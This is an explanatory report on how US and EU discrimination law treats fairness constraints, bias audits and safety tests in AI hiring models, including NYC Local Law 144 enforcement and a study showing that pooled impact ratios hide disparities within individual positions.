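Some public employment services used to rank people's test scores only against those of others of the same race, a practice known as race-norming. Congress banned it in 1991. Under the amendment, reproduced in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, an employer may not adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, with no exception for good intentions.

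It is less clear that a hiring model is a "test". Pauline Kim, one of the law professors who answered the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, suggests in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a model that relies on historical data such as résumés, instead of responses to set tasks, might fall outside the ban. This would not help the employer much, because Title VII also forbids making sex or race "a motivating factor" in a decision, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

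The ban does not list age, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that federal age discrimination law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, so a lower cut-off for older applicants carries much less federal risk than one for women.

Training under a constraint is harder to classify. The finished model gives the same score to any two people with the same résumé, and nobody alters a score afterwards, so the employer has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply. Carl's lawyer could reply that the employer built the alteration into the model. No American court appears to have decided the question.

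### Ricci, SFFA and Ames

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated against the candidates who did well on a firefighters' exam by discarding the results. The city could justify discarding them only with "a strong basis in evidence" that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

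A failed safety test shows only that there is a disparity or too little data to rule one out, so it would not meet that standard. A search for alternatives would provide better evidence, because it can show that a fairer model works equally well.

The timing of a model change also matters. Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly, because New Haven had announced the exam and the candidates had spent time and money studying for it. Applicants have no comparable stake in a model's weights, so in Kim's view an employer can still change the model for future applicants. An employer should therefore run its safety test before anyone applies. Scoring a group of applicants, disliking the selection rates and rescoring the same people with another model would be much closer to what New Haven did.

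*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to Black and colleagues, the Court decided the case under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private organisations. Harvard was covered because it accepted federal money. The ruling therefore matters most to public employers. It can still influence Title VII cases because the statute covering Harvard uses much the same language, as Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion. Employment lawyers warned at the time that the decision could have a chilling effect on workplaces (HR Dive, 2026).

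Black and colleagues argue that SFFA does not threaten the search for less discriminatory models. The Court objected to race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, and a search does not use anyone's race to decide their application. But they concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said her employer had favoured gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required members of a majority group to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so Carl doesn't have to prove more than Eva would. *Ames* did not decide which uses of a protected characteristic count as discrimination.

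### The case that race-aware design is lawful

Kim's main argument is that legal scholars should first ask whether a particular use of race in building a model is discrimination at all. Many instead assume that any such use is discrimination, and then ask whether the law on affirmative action excuses it. That law puts a heavy burden on the employer.

Courts accept some decisions that employers make with race or sex in mind. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), a man sued after an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool and then hired a woman. The appeals court held that having to compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants is not a legal injury. Kim argues that employers may similarly remove biased data, such as ratings from supervisors who underrated equally productive Black employees, because white applicants have no right to an unfair advantage.

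The same reasoning applies to the choice of what to predict. Kim describes a healthcare algorithm that used medical spending to measure need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because they received less care than other patients who were equally ill. When researchers had it predict chronic conditions instead, the disparity fell substantially and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers chose the better target with race in mind, but no patient's score depended on their race.

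Kim's argument about causation is more ambitious. To win, a rejected applicant normally has to show that race or sex caused the rejection, but there is no single correct model to compare the result with. Even removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result. A white applicant who fails under one model might have failed under many others designed without race in mind.

Kim and Deborah Hellman, another law professor, go further and defend some uses of race or sex at the moment of decision. A feature may predict well for one group and badly for another. Kim's example is unstable housing, which might predict reoffending less well among Black defendants than among white ones. A model that can't use race has to give housing the same weight for everyone. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) summarises Hellman's view that leaving such a feature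 out for the group it doesn't predict would not be disparate treatment. The argument about accuracy is reasonable, but it doesn't help an employer that uses separate cut-offs to reach a target ratio. Kim accepts that methods aimed at proportional outcomes for their own sake probably break the law.

### The case that it is not

The argument about causation is weakest for the kind of constraint that comes with a guarantee. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, treats a race-aware constraint as disparate treatment that needs a justification. Kim reports that Bent's test is to remove the constraint and see whose results change. This is easy with a Seldonian algorithm, because the employer can rerun the same software on the same records with the same random seed but no constraint, then compare the two shortlists to see who lost a place. Kim is right that the unconstrained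 model isn't the only legitimate one, but a judge may well think it is the obvious comparison.

It also isn't enough that the finished model doesn't use race as an input. Kim agrees that a designer who used data on race to find proxies, then trained a model to use them to exclude Black applicants, would break the law. After *Ames*, Carl can argue that the same reasoning protects him when the software finds proxies that favour women. The employer has to answer that reducing an unjustified disparity is a different purpose from excluding a group. That answer is persuasive when the employer can point to biased ratings or a useless feature, but much less so when its only explanation is that the ratio had to reach 0.8. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) concludes that there is no clear legal test for the use of proxies.

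In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) find that courts in university admissions cases demand individual consideration and reject formal, numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. This is a problem for public bodies that use fairness constraints, which are numerical by design. Ho and Xiang would like to keep such methods and, according to Stanford HAI, see a possible solution in government contracting law, which has long allowed explicit preferences. They wrote before SFFA, and that solution now looks less secure.

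A private employer that loses the argument about disparate treatment could still defend its actions as part of a lawful affirmative action plan. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court approved a plan at Kaiser Aluminum that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Black workers made up 39% of the local workforce but held 1.83% of the skilled jobs at the plant. The plan was temporary and left the other half of the places open to white workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court approved a plan under which an agency with no women in its 238 skilled positions promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 ahead of a man with 75.

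A standard fairness constraint doesn't fit these cases well. Employers typically apply it to every job, whether or not women are badly under-represented there, and with no end date. An employer could write a narrower one for a single job with a history of exclusion, but would still have to deal with the 1991 ban.

The federal government now opposes such plans. On 29 June 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which it described as contrary to Title VII's text and later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). *US federal* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the agency relied on *Ames*. Employers that followed the guidelines in good faith had a defence if they were sued, but according to DirectEmployers (2026), that defence no longer covers actions taken after the withdrawal.

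In an opinion issued the same month, the Justice Department went further and objected even to neutral changes made for racial balance. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group including former EEOC leaders called the opinion legally flawed and warned that it could mislead employers. The agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand. But the current Court could overrule those decisions, and an employer that relies on them should expect the federal government to oppose it.

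### The limits on positive action in EU law

EU law uses the term "positive action" for measures that make up for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The directives allow member states to adopt such measures but generally don't require them. Weerts and colleagues point out that some national laws leave out private employers, so a company may have this option in one country but not another.

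The Court of Justice has been strict about preferences in hiring and promotion. In *Kalanke* (1995), two employees of Bremen's parks department competed for a post as section manager. Managers wanted to promote Mr Kalanke, but the staff committee objected and the post had to go to Ms Glissmann (Brems 1995, *Case Law*). Bremen's rule gave priority to equally qualified women where women were under-represented. The Court rejected the rule because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority".

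In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule with a saving clause that allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it struck down a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

A hard limit on selection rates closely resembles the rules that failed. With separate cut-offs, Fay is automatically shortlisted ahead of Carl despite her lower score. Weerts and colleagues conclude that such methods are unlikely to be lawful as positive action. They say the same of any model trained to equalise selection or error rates when base rates differ, which they call a "hidden" quota. *CHEZ* supports this view of training under a constraint, because the reason for adopting a practice can make it direct discrimination. A bonus for part-time work that exists only to raise the number of women selected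 is therefore at serious risk of being unlawful.

Weerts and colleagues suggest a milder version that might survive legal scrutiny. The employer would treat candidates as equally qualified if their scores fell within a narrow band, prefer the under-represented group within that band, and let a person make exceptions. In the example, a band of five points would make Carl and Eva equally qualified, but both are already on the shortlist. Fay is ten points behind Carl, so the shortlist stays at three men and one woman, which shows that a preference used only to break ties can't guarantee a particular ratio.

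A saving clause also undermines the guarantee, because if reviewers can make exceptions for individual men, the final selection rates depend on the reviewers as well as the model. Without that discretion, the preference is automatic and no longer protected under *Marschall*.

The best reply is that many fairness constraints aren't positive action. Weerts and colleagues argue that calling them preferences assumes the original model was neutral. In the earlier example, managers recorded 30 of 100 women as suitable when 50 were. Correcting that mistake removes an unfair advantage for men without giving women an advantage over equally suitable men. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of the dating app Breeze, which wanted to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute found that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze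 was obliged to act.

This argument is convincing when the employer has evidence about the labels, but a constraint on selection rates doesn't provide that evidence. If the managers had overlooked ten women instead of twenty, equal selection rates would overcorrect, and the constraint doesn't identify the women they overlooked. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer methods that address the faulty measurement, such as a different target or better data. Article 4a of the AI Act doesn't resolve the issue, because it permits the use of sensitive data to correct bias but makes no exception to the equality directives.

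### The record helps both sides

An employer has to keep the formula, the group data and the test reports to prove that it enforced a constraint. With a Seldonian algorithm, the formula may state that women's selection rate must be at least 80% of men's. A regulator would see that file as evidence of care, but Carl's lawyer would see it as an admission that sex influenced the model's design. An employer that keeps no such file has less to fear from Carl, but it can't prove the guarantee to anyone and has less evidence to defend itself with if a woman sues over a disparity.

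The employer can partly avoid this problem by training candidate models without any data on sex and using that data only in the safety test. The guarantee is just as strong, because the test doesn't depend on how the developer searched for candidates. If the employer tests several candidates, it divides δ among them as usual. The file shows that data on sex wasn't used in training. But training no longer favours models that are likely to pass the test, so the employer will get "No Solution Found" more often.

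Measuring carries the least legal risk in both the United States and the EU, and it seems necessary for enforcing discrimination law. Choosing between models before anyone applies is also fairly safe under existing court decisions, although the Justice Department's reasoning could apply to it when the employer's aim is to change the racial balance. Separate cut-offs by race or sex are the riskiest, and in American hiring they are probably unlawful whenever the score counts as a test.

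The law is least settled on training under a constraint, the standard method for producing a high-confidence guarantee. In 2022, Kim found no case law on race-aware model design, and neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice appears to have ruled on this method since. Until one of them does, an employer that trains this way should be able to explain what was wrong with the unconstrained model, and a ratio below 0.8 is unlikely to be a sufficient explanation.

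## What US state and city AI laws give in return for testing

Several US states and cities have passed laws on AI in hiring. Depending on where an employer hires, testing a model for bias might give the employer a legal defence, evidence, permission to use the model, or nothing.

| Law | What testing earns | What a fairness guarantee is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, replaced before it took effect | part of a programme that led to a presumption of reasonable care | useful, but not enough for the presumption |
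| Colorado's SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | no presumption, because the duty of care is gone | possible evidence in a discrimination case |
| California's employment rules, since 1 October 2025 | relevant evidence, as is a lack of testing | depends on its quality and how the employer responded |
| Texas's AI act, since 1 January 2026 | a defence for companies that discover their own violations | little, because a disparity alone doesn't prove a violation |
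| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, since 1 January 2026 | no specific reward | possible evidence about the model's effects |
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | permission to use the tool, whatever the result | doesn't replace the audit, but makes a good published ratio likelier |

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado came closest to giving testing legal weight. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed an act that required developers of high-risk AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Employers and others who used the systems had a similar duty. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care as long as it had complied with the act's detailed requirements. For an employer, these included a risk management programme, regular impact assessments, a yearly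 check for discrimination and notices to applicants.

The presumption depended on following these steps, not on the result. An employer with a proved impact ratio of at least 0.8 would not have qualified without an impact assessment, while one with a ratio of 0.6 could have qualified by completing every step. The attorney general could then have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that the employer knew about the 0.6 ratio and did nothing. A high-confidence guarantee would have been useful in the impact assessment, but the yearly check would also have needed data on recent applicants.

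The act also gave a company that had broken the rules a defence if it could show that it had found the violation through testing, feedback or internal review, had cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework. The burden of proving this defence was on the company, under a clause reproduced by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. The act excluded self-testing from its definition of algorithmic discrimination, so an employer would not have broken the act merely by running a model to look for bias.

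None of this took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026 after heavy criticism from industry. The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer.

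In December 2025, President Trump's executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This objection applies better to a strict fairness constraint than to Colorado's act, which set no ratio and required only reasonable care. But the concern had some basis, because reducing the disparity would have been an obvious way for a company to limit its risk.

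The lawsuit and the order made the act harder to keep, but they only partly explain why it was replaced. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that legislators had been working on a revision since 2024. The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he was perhaps ahead of his time.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must instead document their systems, notify people and give them certain rights, including review, when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology broadly enough to include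 scores, rankings and recommendations, so an ordinary screening model probably counts. The law applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Without a duty of care, a testing programme has no presumption to support. A fairness guarantee also does not help satisfy the new duties on notice and review.

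The guarantee could still matter if someone sues, because developers and deployers remain liable for discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) highlight a provision that voids contract clauses shifting a party's liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools to another party. If a vendor promises an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and agrees to pay any damages if the employer loses a discrimination case, the agreement to pay is void to the extent that the employer's own conduct was discriminatory. The employer can still use the vendor's proof as evidence.

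### California, Texas and Illinois

California has the most direct rules on how testing counts in court. The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's employment discrimination law, made evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims and to any available defence. The court may consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

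A high-confidence guarantee would rate well on quality, but its scope may be a weakness if it covers only sex, or only the model and not the recruiters. A three-year-old guarantee would rate poorly on recency.

The employer's response to a failed test could matter most. If the software returns "No Solution Found" and the employer goes back to an older model without testing it, a rejected applicant can point to the failed test. California also requires employers to keep the data from automated decisions for four years, so the applicant's lawyer may be able to compare the guarantee with the decisions that followed.

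This approach puts pressure on employers that test only under attorney-client privilege, since an employer that won't disclose its tests may have trouble showing that it made any effort.

By contrast, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing or in certain other ways. This defence resembles part of Colorado's abandoned act.

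A bound on selection rates does little to show compliance with the Texas law, because a selection-rate ratio of 0.5 does not by itself violate it. A test for unequal treatment, such as changing only the applicant's name on a résumé, would be more useful. Training under a constraint might add legal risk, since the attorney general could cite the constraint's formula as evidence of intent. Employers in Texas still have to comply with Title VII, which lets applicants sue over discriminatory effects.

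Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act forbid employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and require them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The amendments don't require audits or give special credit for testing. An employer can offer a guarantee as evidence that its model doesn't have a discriminatory effect, but that evidence has the same weaknesses as in a federal case.

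### What New York City's auditors compute

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the main real-world trial of legally requiring employers to publish a fairness metric. The yearly bias audit described earlier applies to promotions as well as hiring, and employers must also notify candidates who live in the city.

If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The combined categories can reveal the fairness gerrymandering described earlier.

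If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This lets auditors compare groups without knowing the employer's cut-off, but the cut-off may be much higher than the median. In the earlier example of a rising cut-off, the women's ratio was about 0.9 when half the men passed and 0.77 when only 5% did. An audit based on the median would give a ratio close to 0.9 even if the employer interviewed only the top 5%.

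There is no pass mark. The city's own example of a "culture fit" tool, with 168 applicants, shows how far a legal tool can fall below the four-fifths benchmark:

| Category in the city's example | Applicants | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic applicants | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| White applicants | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
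| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that employers don't have to take any specific action in response to an audit. Employers must still obey discrimination law, and the statute preserves applicants' right to sue, so completing the audit is no defence to a discrimination claim.

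The example also shows why an impact ratio needs a margin of error, which the rules don't require. Only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median. With so few people, the tool's true rate for Asian women could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish its numbers. But a percentage is a poor guide to reliability. Under this rule, an auditor can't leave out a category of four people in a sample of 168, but can leave out 1,900 people in a sample of 100,000, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate.

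Missing information is another problem. The department doesn't allow auditors to infer people's race or sex, which avoids the errors described earlier but leaves many people out of the calculation. In the city's example, a résumé screener selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates was 0.84. The race or sex of another 250 people was unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be below 0.8.

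In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They show that, allowing for missing demographic data, the audited tools could often fall below the four-fifths threshold.

A high-confidence guarantee doesn't satisfy the law, because the audit must normally use data from the tool's actual use. An employer may use other test data only if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the department hasn't defined. The guarantee's main value is indirect, in that an employer that has enforced a limit on selection rates has less reason to fear the figures it must publish.

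### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Most employers appear to publish neither an audit report nor a notice to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

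A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

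Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark, perhaps suspiciously few. In a related study, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail it. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website.

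The penalties help to explain this. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. An employer with a bad ratio might reasonably fear a fine less than the discrimination lawsuit that could follow from publishing it. The requirement to publish therefore discourages compliance among the employers whose results the public most needs to see. A law could reduce this problem by requiring employers to send every audit to the regulator.

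In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

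A complaint-based system was a poor choice for this law, even with a working helpline, because applicants often can't tell whether an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive across its work, with more money and staff and a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic hiring and management tools affect employees. Better enforcement should lead to more published audits, but employers still won't know what ratio is acceptable.

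### How a pooled ratio hides disparities

A correct audit can still miss serious disparities, because the rules let auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, even when those employers are hiring for different types of jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Suppose ten employers use one vendor's tool, and each has 100 Black and 100 white applicants. At each of nine employers, the tool selects 56 Black and 58 white applicants. At the tenth, it selects 36 Black and 60 white applicants, a ratio of 0.60. The pooled selection rates are 54% and 58.2%, and all ten employers can publish the pooled ratio of 0.93.

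A Stanford-led study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), shows that this happens with real hiring data. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

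Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

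Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' researchers had also found no problem in the combined figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, since the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. With hundreds of positions, some gaps would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

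After the correction, about 11% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5% against Asian applicants. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 26% of all applications from that group. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the group with the highest selection rate, 11,513 more of these applications would have received a recommendation. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320.

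The results also varied by occupation:

| Occupation | Impact ratio, Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact | Impact ratio, Asian applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 5 of 34 | 0.90 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 16 of 115 | 0.88 | 10 of 140 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 8 of 48 | 0.85 | 7 of 61 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 2 of 8 | 0.79 | 1 of 10 |
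| Sales | 0.94 | 2 of 64 | 0.87 | 1 of 68 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 3 of 41 | 0.81 | 2 of 43 |

Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematics, for example, one position in six had adverse impact against Black applicants, but the impact ratio for the occupation as a whole was just above 0.8. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8.

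This is strong evidence against relying on pooled ratios, but it isn't a direct test of Local Law 144. The data predate the law's enforcement and include applicants from many countries, and about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers couldn't measure whether the models identified good workers or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so they don't conclude that any employer broke the law.

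The findings are particularly relevant to fairness constraints because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had trained all of them under a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why disparities appeared anyway. The models may have only narrowly met the limit on pymetrics' test data, or real applicants may have differed from the people in that data. A safety test with a confidence bound would help with the first problem but not the second.

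In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also suspects that the employees whose gameplay the models learned from were not very diverse.

Combining results across the stages of a hiring process can hide disparities, just as combining results across employers can. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. It still found five disparities within the process, arising from the mix of vacancies, the keywords staff chose, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and employers' final choices.

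Some harms don't show up in group ratios. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The company reused people's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. An applicant could therefore think they had several separate chances when the same model was scoring the same games each time. If these repeated rejections were equally common in every racial group, every impact ratio could be 1.

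Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. This would be a clear improvement, but it shrinks the samples. Black applicants sent roughly 200 applications per position in this data, well short of the 650 to 3,700 people per group that the safety test needed in the earlier example. Data on a single position can therefore reveal a large disparity but will often be too sparse to rule one out. Auditors could publish each position's ratio with a margin of error, and pool positions only when the same model screens applicants for similar work.
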